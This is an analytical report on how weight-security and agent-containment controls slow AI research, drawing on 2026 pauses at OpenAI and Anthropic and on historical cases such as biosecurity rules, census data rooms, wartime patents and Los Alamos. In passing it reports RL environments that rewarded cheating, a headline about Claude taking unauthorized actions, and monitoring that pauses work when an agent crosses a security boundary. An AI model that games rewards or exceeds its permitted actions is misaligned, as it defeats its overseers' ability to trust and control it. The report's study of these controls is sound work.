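| Company | What stopped | How long | Main purpose |
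|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the tasks and software used for RL | About a month from April | Removing faulty tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating |
| Anthropic | Most new product features | From spring; most teams had finished by early summer | Defending the company's systems, including those that hold the weights |
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A limited service returned fairly quickly; many workloads were still paused on 18 August | Containing agents |
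| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Containing and monitoring agents |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Restarted on 28 August | Containment, monitoring and more evidence that the models behave as intended |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August | Containing and monitoring agents |

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Among these statements, this is the clearest acknowledgement from a company that security work has slowed its research, and it describes delays that had already happened. Some of the controls OpenAI introduced would also hinder a thief, such as isolating risky workloads from the internet, removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing the number of standing privileges.

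Even so, the pauses are weak evidence of how much weight security slows research day to day. The new controls were meant to contain agents, so they mainly limit what a model and the code it writes can reach, while weight security also limits what people may do. A researcher whose agents have lost internet access can presumably still look up an error message herself, but a colleague working on an isolated network can't. OpenAI was also holding back its largest RL run until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended, which stronger security would not have provided. It doesn't say how much of the delay came from waiting for that evidence.

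Much of the lost time also came from changing over quickly. In mid-August, OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold until engineers could move them to the new environments. Once moved, a workload can run again, though perhaps a little slower than before. A company that stopped all its research for two weeks would lose about 4% of one year's work, but only once, while the rule from the earlier example that cut iterations by 12% loses about three weeks of progress every year. OpenAI didn't stop everything, and according to Fortune, smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

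OpenAI said on 1 September that it had delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its next major model, while it strengthened and tested the protections. It was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs at that point.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents takes roughly 20% of the compute used to run the models being monitored, although the share varies a lot between workloads. If a company can't get more chips, monitored work that used 100 units of compute now uses 120, so the company can do 17% less of it. If half of its research compute goes to monitored work, it has about 8% less useful compute, and its research output falls by about 4%, assuming equal weights on labour and compute. A company that can buy more chips spends money on the monitoring instead. This estimate is for monitoring agents, and a company could protect its weights without most of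 that monitoring, or do all of it and still leave them poorly protected.

The monitoring can also interrupt research. When an alert indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The time lost depends on how often false alarms occur, which OpenAI doesn't disclose.

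### Anthropic's security effort in April

In early April, Anthropic began work more directly related to weight security. The company had concluded that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and it put this effort ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily stopped training new models to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

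This effort started nearly four months before Anthropic disclosed the July incidents, and Fortune (2026) also dates the engineers' move to April. It therefore does not appear to be a response to those incidents, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes it alongside the later pauses.

If all 150 engineers spent three months on this work, it took about 38 person-years. That is a substantial amount of time, but most of it probably came out of product development rather than research, since these were product engineers and their teams stopped building new features. Anthropic doesn't say how many researchers moved or which projects they left. The work was temporary, and by early summer most teams had met the criteria for going back.

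The controls remain in place. Fewer people and automated accounts now have standing access to the systems that contain model weights or customer data, and Anthropic's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default. Weight security calls for restrictions like these. Anthropic doesn't report how they affected researchers' working weeks after the engineers had gone back, which would be direct evidence of the ongoing slowdown.

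Even Anthropic might find it hard to isolate the effect of its security effort. In the same month, it froze all changes to its production RL environments, the tasks and scoring software used to train its models, after finding that some environments rewarded cheating and that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. An RL researcher who got less done that April could have been slowed by the freeze, the security effort or both.

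The companies' wording should also be read carefully, because "great cost and delays" and "not significantly reduced" could describe the same loss. Both companies published these accounts during a public debate about whether AI development should slow down. A company has a motive to emphasise the burden of its safeguards if it wants credit for caution, and to play it down if it wants to reassure investors that the safeguards are practical.

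### What a measurement would require

The most useful evidence would be iteration times from before and after a company introduced a control. A large company could collect enough of it fairly quickly. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of iterations needed in each period is

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of iteration times and d is the difference the company wants to detect. This gives it about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For the earlier example, in which a rule lengthens the average iteration from 3 days to 3.4, d is 0.4. If iteration times vary widely, with a standard deviation of 3 days, the company needs about 900 iterations before the change and 900 after it. A hundred researchers who each complete 83 a year would produce 900 in less than six weeks. In practice the company would need more, because the iterations of one researcher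 tend to resemble each other.

The comparison would be more convincing if some teams adopted the control earlier than others, because the company could then separate the control's effect from other changes over the same period. OpenAI moved to the new environments gradually, but it prioritized safety and alignment work, so any difference between the early and late groups could reflect the kind of research they do. A company making this comparison would also have to ask researchers which experiments they had dropped because of the control.

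OpenAI and Anthropic presumably already have some of the raw data in their records of when requests came in and when jobs started and finished. Their public accounts of the 2026 changes don't include iteration times from before or after any control was introduced.

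## What strict security cost research in other fields

Without before-and-after figures from AI companies, the best comparisons come from other fields. Microbiologists, economists, inventors and nuclear weapons scientists have all worked under strict security rules, and researchers have measured some of these groups' output with and without the rules. Most studies counted papers, patents or dollars rather than days of waiting, so they are better evidence that strict security hinders research than of how long an AI researcher would wait.

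### Dangerous pathogens

After anthrax spores mailed to US addresses killed five people in 2001, Congress tightened the rules for a list of dangerous organisms and toxins, called select agents, through the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002. Laboratories that keep select agents must register. Everyone who handles them needs a legitimate reason and must pass a government security check, and the government approves and tracks each shipment between laboratories. An AI company takes similar steps, on a much smaller scale, when it removes private copies of the weights and keeps a list of people with access. More than 13,000 people had approval to work with select agents at the end of 2012, whereas under RAND's SL3 benchmark at most 100 people can run arbitrary code on the weights.

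Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared US research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after these laws. They counted research papers, leaving out those the rules wouldn't affect, such as review articles, and set them against the research funding for each organism. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't on the list. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, a review of the rules and their effects, gives the results for all three:

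| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

The fall for *Klebsiella* suggests that microbiology papers were becoming more expensive for reasons unrelated to the rules. If the number of papers per million dollars had fallen by the same 35% for the other two pathogens, it would have been about 11 for anthrax instead of 3, and about 9 for Ebola instead of 6. The actual figures were 73% lower than this for anthrax and 34% lower for Ebola, which the comparison doesn't explain.

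The magazine The Scientist ran its article under the headline *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, but several other changes could have caused much of this fall. Morse points out that the study didn't consider what kind of research people were doing. Animals and the high-containment experiments done on them are expensive, so a shift towards such work would lower the number of papers per dollar. Universities were also making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants. The salary change should have affected *Klebsiella* research too, but a shift to animal experiments may not have.

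The increase in funding is probably a bigger problem for the comparison. Government money for research on likely bioweapons grew several times over after 2001, and a field whose funding jumps usually gets less out of each additional dollar. If the number of papers grows with the square root of funding (an exponent of 0.5, as the earlier model used for labour), a 14-fold rise in anthrax funding would by itself explain the remaining 73% fall. For Ebola, a 2.3-fold rise would be enough. Papers also appear years after the grants that pay for them, so the number per dollar drops for a while whenever funding rises quickly.

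Morse co-chaired the government committee that drew up the framework for the original 1996 rules, so he isn't a neutral critic. But his objections are reasonable, and Dias and colleagues also acknowledge that their data are soft.

The study also shows the effect on spending more clearly than the effect on speed. The total number of papers on these organisms rose markedly after the laws, and new scientists entered the field, though many soon left. In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had used research funds for the required security upgrades. Those upgrades make each paper cost more but don't necessarily make it take longer. The evidence on speed comes from interviews, and nobody measured the delay. Scientists told Dias and colleagues that restrictions on sending organisms and entering laboratories had made collaboration significantly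 slower and more tedious, and nearly all of them complained about paperwork.

The comparison with pathogen research overstates how much strict security would slow AI research. A microbiologist who needs to infect an animal must have the live organism, but most AI researchers can work with a model through an interface that makes its weights hard to copy.

The rules may also have discouraged work that they hardly restricted. International collaboration on anthrax declined, and *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* traces this decline to research that didn't involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. People may avoid a whole subject because part of it has become difficult. A company that restricts its largest model could likewise discourage researchers who only need to query it.

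### Secure rooms for confidential data

The US Census Bureau lets economists study its confidential records on people and firms, but only in secure rooms called research data centres. The rooms have controlled doors, security cameras and a Census employee on site. The data stay on the bureau's servers, which researchers reach over a secure connection. This setup is much like the SL5 draft's secured office with an encrypted line to a distant data centre. To get access, an economist has to submit a proposal, pass a security check and take an oath of confidentiality. Before she can take any results out of the room, reviewers check them for information about individual people or firms.

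Until the mid-1990s, she also had to travel to the bureau's headquarters near Washington. The bureau opened 31 centres around the country between 1994 and 2019. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) used these openings to measure the value of nearby access. They followed 10,060 empirical economists and compared those whose institution got a centre with similar economists elsewhere.

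Such a comparison would be misleading if the centres went to universities that were already improving. To check this, Nagaraj and Tranchero interviewed nine users and administrators, who said that where and when centres opened depended a good deal on chance. Universities often became interested in a centre when their leadership changed or one researcher campaigned for it, and openings could be delayed by years even after the grant was approved. The National Science Foundation, which helped to pay for the centres, also wanted to spread them across the country. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because Berkeley already had one nearby.

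Having a centre at her own institution raised an economist's use of the confidential data by 116 to 118% of the sample average, and the number of papers she published in leading journals by around 18%. This means economists without a centre published about 15% fewer such papers than they would have with one. They could have travelled to another city or worked with someone who already had access, but evidently many did neither.

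This case has the most convincing design of all the cases here. It also gives some evidence that barriers stop people from starting work at all, a loss the earlier formula for waiting doesn't include.

Only part of the 18% gain came from economists who used the data themselves, so it doesn't measure time saved. Others benefited by seeing what their colleagues found and taking up similar topics and methods. Researchers at an AI company can also learn from each other's results, even if only a few of them work with the weights in a guarded room, as long as the company lets them discuss their work. The barrier is also lower inside a company, because walking to another floor takes minutes and the company can pay for more rooms, as the bureau did. The whole network of centres cost a little over $7 million a year to run by 2021, not counting set-up and rent.

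The results also don't measure how much the remaining controls hinder research. Economists with and without a centre on campus face the same security checks and the same review of results, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of either control. The review of results is the closest match outside AI to checking data before it leaves an isolated network, so an estimate of its effect would have been useful.

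Even if the review time were known, it would be hard to use it to estimate the delay in AI research, where iterations are much shorter. If each review took three working days, an economist who needed four reviews during a two-year project would wait 12 days, which would lengthen the project by about 2%. An AI researcher who needed a review in every three-day iteration would spend six days on each iteration instead of three. AI researchers could avoid most of this delay by keeping intermediate results inside the network, as economists do, and exporting only the final ones.

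As a compromise, several statistical agencies in northern Europe give researchers remote access through private networks or devices that check the user's identity biometrically, and the US Census Bureau began offering remote access to some users in 2019. But Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, found that users of the US data are mostly established researchers at prestigious institutions. An AI company that requires a written case for every request might similarly favour senior researchers.

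### Secret patents in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in every 25 filed. The orders covered inventions in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. While an order was in force, the office stopped examining the application, and the inventor could be imprisoned for disclosing the invention without permission. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) reconstructed most of the orders from archives and traced what happened to the inventions and the firms behind them.

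Secrecy orders were easier to impose than to lift. Officials from four agencies reviewed each application that a patent examiner had flagged, and any one of them could recommend an order and have it imposed. Lifting it required all four to agree, which could take two to six months. Officials tended to play safe and leave orders in place. Few orders were lifted individually, and most ended together on 30 November 1945. For applications filed in 1940 and 1941, secrecy doubled the wait for a patent, adding about 2.5 years. A 1951 law limited each order to one year, after which the agency had to ask for a renewal. An AI company can likewise let restrictions on its weights expire unless the security team renews them, rather than making researchers keep renewing their permission to use the weights.

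Gross then compared firms that had received orders on a large share of their wartime applications with firms that had received them on a small share. The more affected a firm was in a given area of technology, the more likely it was to stop patenting there, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. He can't be certain that these firms invented less, because they may have kept their inventions as trade secrets. But large firms should find it easier to rely on trade secrets, and the effect was strongest among small firms, so he thinks they did change their research. The effect may have lasted so long because returning to a field is expensive, or because the 1951 law allowed the government to issue new orders at any time.

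The effect on sales can be seen in the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest US chemical manufacturer. Gross searched five editions for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. A typical edition included about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions included almost none of the terms from secret patents, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

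Secrecy also held back people who might have built on the inventions. Gross measured this by comparing secret patents with each other rather than with ordinary patents. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, and later patents cited these more than one and a half times as often as others of their kind, which would hide the effect in a direct comparison. Since most secrecy orders ended on the same day, an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which summarises an earlier version of the study, later patents cited the secret patents from 1945 15% more often than those from 1940, so the longest secrecy went with about 13% fewer citations.

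The secrecy seems to have worked. New technical terms from the secret patents rarely appeared in other publications until the war was over.

This case is about ideas, so it is a better guide to the harm compartmentalisation does to research than to the harm from protecting weights. The loss might be larger inside a company than among wartime firms, since colleagues normally depend on each other's results far more than competitors do. It might also be smaller, because a manager who knows about two related projects can bring the teams together, and nobody did that for rival firms.

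AI researchers may retreat from work that requires access to restricted weights, as the firms retreated from restricted fields. If every study of a large model's internals needs several security reviews, some researchers will move to topics that don't. Gross's results suggest they might not return when the rules relax.

### Nuclear weapons laboratories

General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the atomic bomb, insisted on strict compartmentalisation. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first urged the government to study the bomb, complained that this delayed the work because people in different compartments each held part of an answer and couldn't put the parts together. Groves considered the rule central to the project's security and thought it also kept scientists working on the bomb instead of on whatever interested them.

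Robert Oppenheimer got a partial exception for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem, and Groves reluctantly tolerated it. The site was remote and guarded, and censors read the mail, but discussion inside was fairly free. An AI company has a similar arrangement if it isolates its network but lets everyone on it read each other's code.

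The Manhattan Project can't show whether Szilard or Groves was right about compartmentalization, because nobody ran the same project under looser rules. Both men were also defending positions they had held throughout the war. Either side can cite the project's success, since Los Alamos had its colloquium while the project as a whole was compartmentalized.

It is also risky to generalise from famous secret projects because they had far more than secrecy in common. The Manhattan Project had enormous funds, scarce materials and many of the best physicists alive. If compartmentalisation had cut its research output by a fifth, the government could have made up for the loss by hiring more people. A secret project without such support might have failed, and few people would have heard of it. The wartime patents offer some evidence that government support matters. The firms that moved away from restricted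 fields were mainly those without government research contracts, while contractors, which had a customer for their secret work, were less affected. The Manhattan Project's success therefore shows that research can be fast under very strict secrecy when a government will spend almost any amount, but not that secrecy does little to slow research.

Later disputes over security at the US energy laboratories produced more opinions than measurements. In 2000, after a series of new security rules, the Energy Secretary set up the Commission on Science and Security, chaired by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary. According to the American Physical Society, the commission's 19 members looked at all the department's laboratories, not only the three that design nuclear weapons, because many of the new measures deeply affected unclassified work. Strict security could similarly affect researchers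 who train small models on a locked-down network.

In 2002 the commission concluded that the department's policies put both its security and its science at risk (Scorcia 2002). If so, better management could have improved both, and a slowdown under badly run rules would be larger than security requires. But a new Energy Secretary had asked the commission to reject the idea that more security necessarily means worse science, so its conclusion is weak evidence against that idea. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations, but that doesn't show whether research then got faster.

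### The Los Alamos shutdown of 2004

Two years later, Los Alamos provided a case with dates and costs. A laser accident had partially blinded a student, and two classified computer disks seemed to be missing. On 16 July 2004, the director suspended all but the most critical work. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an investigation by the US Congress's audit agency, describes how the laboratory sorted its 384 activities by risk and restarted each group after safety and security checks:

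| Risk | Activities | When almost all resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as office work and unclassified computing | 341 | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate, such as light laboratory work | 25 | End of August to November 2004 |
| High, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | October 2004 to February 2005 |

The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million. The agency that oversees the laboratory calculated an upper limit of $370 million, and GAO found that neither figure was accurate. The laboratory hadn't recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown, so it used a formula based on the risk levels. The agency counted a whole unit as shut down until its last activity had resumed, and it included more support costs.

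These methods can give very different results. If 90% of a hypothetical unit's work resumes after one month and the other 10% after seven, the unit loses 1.6 months of work, but the agency's method counts all seven. AI companies could make the same mistake when they estimate their losses from a pause. GAO recommended separate time codes for any future shutdown, a precaution that AI companies could also take with little effort.

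The laboratory's results suffered less than these sums suggest. Many programmes postponed intermediate goals, but their managers said almost all had caught up by the end of September 2005, and the weapons programme changed only one major delivery date. The programmes recovered partly by using up spare time, which left scientists on two warhead programmes less time to analyse tests, or to change a design if a test went wrong. The tests went as predicted. An AI company that kept its release date after a pause by shortening its final evaluations would also appear to have lost nothing.

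Safety problems caused much of the shutdown, so only part of its cost is due to security. The security alarm was false. SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005) reported that the missing disks had never existed, so someone had evidently recorded disks that were never made. Afterwards the laboratory destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the other 20,000 to 20 central vaults run by specialists. A researcher who used to keep a disk in her office now had to fetch it from a vault. This lasting change is similar to replacing private copies of model weights with central stores, so its daily cost is the figure an AI company would most like to know. The estimates of $121 million and $370 million don't include it, because they cover only the shutdown.

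In the following table, the percentages for pathogens, census data and citations are calculated from the published figures.

| Case | What the rules restricted | Loss | Strength of the evidence | Nearest AI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents, after 2002 | Possession and transfer of dangerous organisms | 73% fewer anthrax papers and 34% fewer Ebola papers per dollar, beyond the fall for *Klebsiella* | Weak on cause, because funding surged at the same time | Access lists and fewer copies |
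| Census data, 1994–2019 | Use of confidential data outside secure rooms | About 15% fewer papers in leading journals without a room on site | Strong for distance from the room, none for the review of results | Guarded rooms and secured offices |
| Secret patents, 1940–1945 | Disclosure and sale of inventions | 2.5 years' extra wait for early patents; about 13% fewer citations after the longest secrecy | Fairly strong, but about separate firms | Compartmentalisation |
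| Manhattan Project | Discussion between groups | Not measured | Weak; opinions of participants | Compartmentalisation |
| Energy laboratories, 2002 | Classified work and some unclassified work | Not measured | Weak; expert judgement | Isolated network that also covers small models |
| Los Alamos, 2004–2005 | Almost all work, for one to seven months | $121 million to $370 million; one major delivery date changed | Good for the dates, poor for the cost | Emergency pause, then central stores |

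## Applying strict controls only to some models or only when needed

After the 2004 shutdown, Los Alamos sorted its work by risk and restarted the safest parts first. An AI company could sort its work by risk before it introduces strict controls, and apply the strictest ones only to the few models that need them. It could also build secure facilities now and start using them only when a model becomes dangerous enough to justify the slowdown. Either approach would slow research less, but would leave some weights less protected for at least part of the time.

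### Sorting models, data, code and staff

Brundage imagines a "security vs. convenience" knob that a company sets separately for each model. He would turn it toward security for models that cost billions of dollars to train, were trained on very sensitive data, or perform very sensitive tasks. He doesn't want every AI system locked down, so most would stay convenient to use.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sorts models into only two categories, covered and not covered. Each company chooses capability thresholds, and any model that passes them becomes a "covered model" with full SL5 protection. That protection extends to research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. It also extends to a covered model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which a rival could use to train a copy. The standard does vary its screening of incoming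 data and code by risk, with stricter checks for training data and infrastructure code.

Under the draft, a company assigns each job, rather than each model, one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5) according to its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. People at SenL-1 have ordinary corporate access and sign a confidentiality agreement. Those at SenL-3 must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must give notice of their travel. SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights, who accept restrictions even after they leave the company.

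These obligations may deter some people from taking a job, but they add little time to an experiment. The levels affect research speed mainly by restricting access to the secured rooms, where even a SenL-4 researcher needs a continuous escort. The daily slowdown therefore depends more on which models a company designates as covered than on how finely it divides its staff into levels.

Choosing what to protect is harder for ideas than for weights, where the company at least knows which files to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company might not be able to protect just a few "crown jewels" among its ideas.

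### The same controls on 10%, 40% and 100% of experiments

In the earlier example of the isolated network, the controls added about 1.5 days to a three-day iteration on the large model. If a share q of experiments has to go through these controls, the average iteration takes 3 + 1.5q days.

| Experiments under strict controls | Average iteration | Iterations lost | Research output lost | Months behind after one year |
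|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.15 days | 5% | 2% | 0.3 |
| 40% | 3.6 days | 17% | 9% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 4.5 days | 33% | 18% | 2.2 |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that researchers have nothing else to do while they wait, and the last two columns weight labour and compute equally. On these assumptions, a company that restricts 40% of its experiments instead of all of them avoids about half of the loss in output, and one that restricts only 10% avoids most of it.

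The calculation treats all experiments as equally valuable, though. Suppose one team does all the experiments under strict controls, which make up 10% of the company's total. That team completes 33% fewer iterations and the other teams are unaffected, so the company loses 3.3% of its iterations. If each of the team's experiments is worth five times as much as an ordinary one, the company loses 12% of the value of its research.

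### The newest model is also the best research tool

Experiments on the newest model may well be more useful, since they reveal problems that smaller models don't have. Thieves also want that model most, so a company that sets controls by each model's sensitivity puts its strictest controls on some of its most useful experiments.

The share of controlled work is also likely to grow. If the capability threshold stays fixed, every stronger model that follows will pass it too. A company that starts with one covered model and 10% of its experiments under strict controls could reach 40% or more as its researchers move to newer models. It can reverse this by raising the threshold, which is reasonable once anyone can download an equally capable model for free. But a model that could help someone build a weapon is still dangerous if stolen, even after its developer has made a better one.

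Using models as research assistants makes the problem worse. Under the SL5 draft, any system with network access to a covered model has to be inside the secured rooms, so a researcher who trains only small models has to work there too if she wants the best assistant. In the earlier example, isolation lengthened her iterations from 3 days to about 3.3. If the stronger assistant saves her half a day per iteration, each one takes 2.8 days inside, compared with 3 days outside with a weaker assistant. Working inside is faster, but without any controls she would have the same assistant and take 2.5 days. The controls therefore reduce the number of iterations she can complete by 11% if she works inside and 17% if she works outside.

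A company whose best model helps everyone with their work can't confine the slowdown to the few people who study its weights. The SL5 draft allows AI agents to run experiments outside the weight enclaves, but this doesn't solve the problem because those experiments still run on the isolated network.

### Models that customers use

A company can't keep a model on an isolated network and also sell access to it online. RAND makes an exception to SL5 isolation for copies that serve customers ("production use"). In 2024, it judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

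The exception also weakens the case for isolating the research copy of the same model, because a thief needs only one of them. Suppose the research copy and the production copy each have a 10% risk of theft per year. The combined risk is 19%, and perfect isolation of the research copy would lower it to 10%. If the production copy is much easier to steal, with a 20% risk compared with 5% for the research copy, the same isolation would make researchers wait just as long but lower the combined risk only from 24% to 20%.

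Strict research controls are most worthwhile for models that a company uses only internally, or in the months before a release. A company could extend that period by keeping its best model to itself and selling a weaker one, though it would then give up revenue instead of research time.

### Preparing now and switching later

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by the Institute for Progress in 2025, proposes that the United States develop the tools for SL5 now, even if companies don't deploy all of them immediately. Nevo, who wrote the essay and led RAND's study of weight security, calls this "optionality" and argues that it "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress".

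He proposes a government-led programme lasting two to three years. It would include small pilot facilities able to run models but not to do the initial large-scale training. Staff would learn to work in them, and engineers would use them to test equipment before building at full size. The pilots could also host sensitive work for government clients and serve as "emergency" sites for a model not recognised as critical until after training. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

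Nevo also suggests that government agencies could apply the controls themselves after receiving a model from a company. The company's research would then continue at full speed, but the copy it kept would be no safer than before.

Nevo's claim about speed is mostly right, because a secure data centre doesn't slow researchers until they use it. But preparation takes engineers and chips. If a company takes 4% of its research staff off their projects to prepare, its research output falls by about 2%, which puts it a week behind after a year. If it fills a secure site with 5% of its chips and leaves them idle, it loses another 2.5%. The company can avoid both losses by hiring more engineers and using the chips for ordinary work until it switches to the secure site, though it would then need to check the chips for tampering. Under Nevo's plan, government agencies would fund much of the development,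 which would leave companies less of this work.

Some of this preparation has to begin years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers must build in security features before they finalise a design, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise starting early on buildings, staff vetting and supply chains. RAND generally recommends completing one security level before investing in the next, but a company that needs several levels within a few years may have to begin the slow parts of the higher ones before finishing the lower ones.

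Vetting may also need the government's help, because private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a state can. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a US presidential memorandum from June 2026 directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on securing the most advanced models. The memorandum lists help with vetting staff as one form this work could take.

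The SL5 Task Force currently aims to let companies activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, and to offer this option by 2028 or 2029. Other descriptions of the project are more optimistic. The project page of the Institute for Security and Technology, which used to host the group, gives the three to six months mentioned earlier, and the institute's staff biography of Lisa Thiergart gives one to three months. These are all goals, and no AI company has yet tried such a switch.

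Even six months could be too long. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so a company might need SL5 before the preparations are complete. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that, without a special effort, AI would probably automate AI research before any company reached SL5.

### What a hurried switch costs

A company can build a secure data centre in advance, but its researchers can't fully adapt to strict controls until they work under them. Researchers have to learn which data to save from an experiment they can't log in to, and engineers have to rewrite internal tools that rely on an internet connection. Many of OpenAI's workloads had to wait for similar changes in the summer of 2026.

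A quick switch to strict controls loses less research than a gradual one only if the switch itself isn't too disruptive. Suppose strict controls on all experiments will reduce a company's output by 18%, as in the last row of the table, and must be fully in place by a certain date. If the company phases them in evenly over the two years before that date, it loses an average of 9% of its output, or about 2.2 months of progress. If it works normally for 18 months and switches in the last six, it loses less overall only if its output falls by less than 36% during those six months. Halting all research for two months would lose almost as much progress as the entire gradual switch.

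The gradual approach has benefits beyond those two years. If practice and better tools reduce the permanent loss from 18% to 12%, the company gains about 0.7 months of progress every year afterwards. Its models are also better protected during the transition. But a company that waits may be able to buy better tools than it could build today. Brundage expects security tools to become cheaper and easier to use, and cites single sign-on, which made logging in safer and simpler. He adds, however, that nobody will find out how cheap they can become without trying.

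He also describes companies as increasing their security bit by bit, as far as they think they can manage. He thinks this won't be enough to stop the most capable states from stealing the powerful systems he expected soon. A gradual approach therefore needs a date by which the strictest controls will be in place, or the company may never adopt them.

Companies could estimate how much switching to strict controls would slow research by trying it on a small scale first. A team that spent a month on an isolated network would find many of the missing packages and broken tools while everyone else kept working. The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a project listing from MATS, a research training programme. One proposed project, "air gap implementation & benchmarking researcher productivity",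 could provide the before-and-after figures that AI companies haven't published.

### Theft before the switch

Strict controls can't recover weights that someone has already copied, and the company might never know about the theft. Suppose a lightly guarded model has a 2% chance of being stolen each month. If the company decides after a year to switch to strict controls, there is already a 22% chance that a thief has the weights. If the switch takes another six months and the monthly risk stays the same until it is complete, the chance rises to 30%.

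It also has to find every private copy that researchers made under the looser rules, because a thief can steal any remaining copy without breaking into the new facility.

The damage from an early theft depends partly on how quickly models improve. If the stolen model is a year old and its developer has since built a much better one, the thief gains less of a competitive advantage, but the model's dangerous abilities remain just as dangerous.

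The safest approach would be to apply strict controls to a new model from the first day of training. But a company can't be sure what a model will be able to do until after training, so it would have to apply the controls to some models that turn out not to need them. It would also need a secure site large enough for training. Nevo's pilot facilities aren't designed for that, so any model moved into one will have been trained somewhere less secure.

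A company can reduce this risk without adopting every control early. From the start, it can keep fewer copies of the weights and monitor outgoing data, while most researchers work much as before. It could then reserve the isolated network and the code reviews in the enclave for models that cross its threshold.

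## Whether lost speed, rather than money, is what holds companies back

Companies could phase in strict security or keep it for a few models, yet none is known to meet even the full SL4 benchmark. One explanation is that they can afford the money but not the lost speed. Brundage makes this argument most clearly. In steps, it goes:

1. Strict security slows research substantially.
2. The leading companies are only a few months apart, so a slower company loses its place.
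3. The cash cost of security is small beside their budgets.
4. Lost speed is therefore what deters them.

Brundage says security is expensive mainly because it slows things down, and "not so much in terms of direct costs." AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, takes the same view of SL5. It expects that a company would become less competitive if it were the only one to adopt SL5, and says this is why no company plans to. It says its view of the costs is an impression from conversations with security people.

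Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth may not be. A company could expect to lose a lot of speed but hold back for another reason, for instance because the equipment doesn't exist yet.

### How much speed is at stake

There is little evidence on how large the slowdown is, but the argument that lost speed holds companies back looks weak at the lower security levels. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it wrote that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards "unilaterally and at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". If one company can manage that burden alone, lost speed is a poor reason for its rivals to do less. The argument is more plausible for SL4 and SL5.

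At those levels, people expect much larger delays. An Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0 wrote in a personal post that there is no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed programmes within about two years without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. Such a delay is far larger than the 18% loss of output in the earlier example, where every experiment ran under strict controls. That example covered only the daily slowdown once the controls are running, while the employee was describing the wait until the controls exist.

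Brundage notes that weak security can also slow a company down later, if it leads to a major incident, but people are bad at planning for that, and the public may never learn of a theft. The expected time saved may also be small. If better security removes a 10% yearly chance of an incident that stops research for two months, it saves 0.2 months a year on average. Under the strict controls in the example, the company fell 2.2 months behind in the first year.

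### How close the competitors are

Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models, though some had bigger leads in narrow areas. He thought the US companies were further ahead of DeepSeek than some commentators believed, largely because they had more computing power. He warned that this could change quickly if China directed more of its chips to DeepSeek.

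His estimate is more than a year old and rests on his own judgement. The Anthropic employee's February 2026 post gives it some support, saying that some companies close behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

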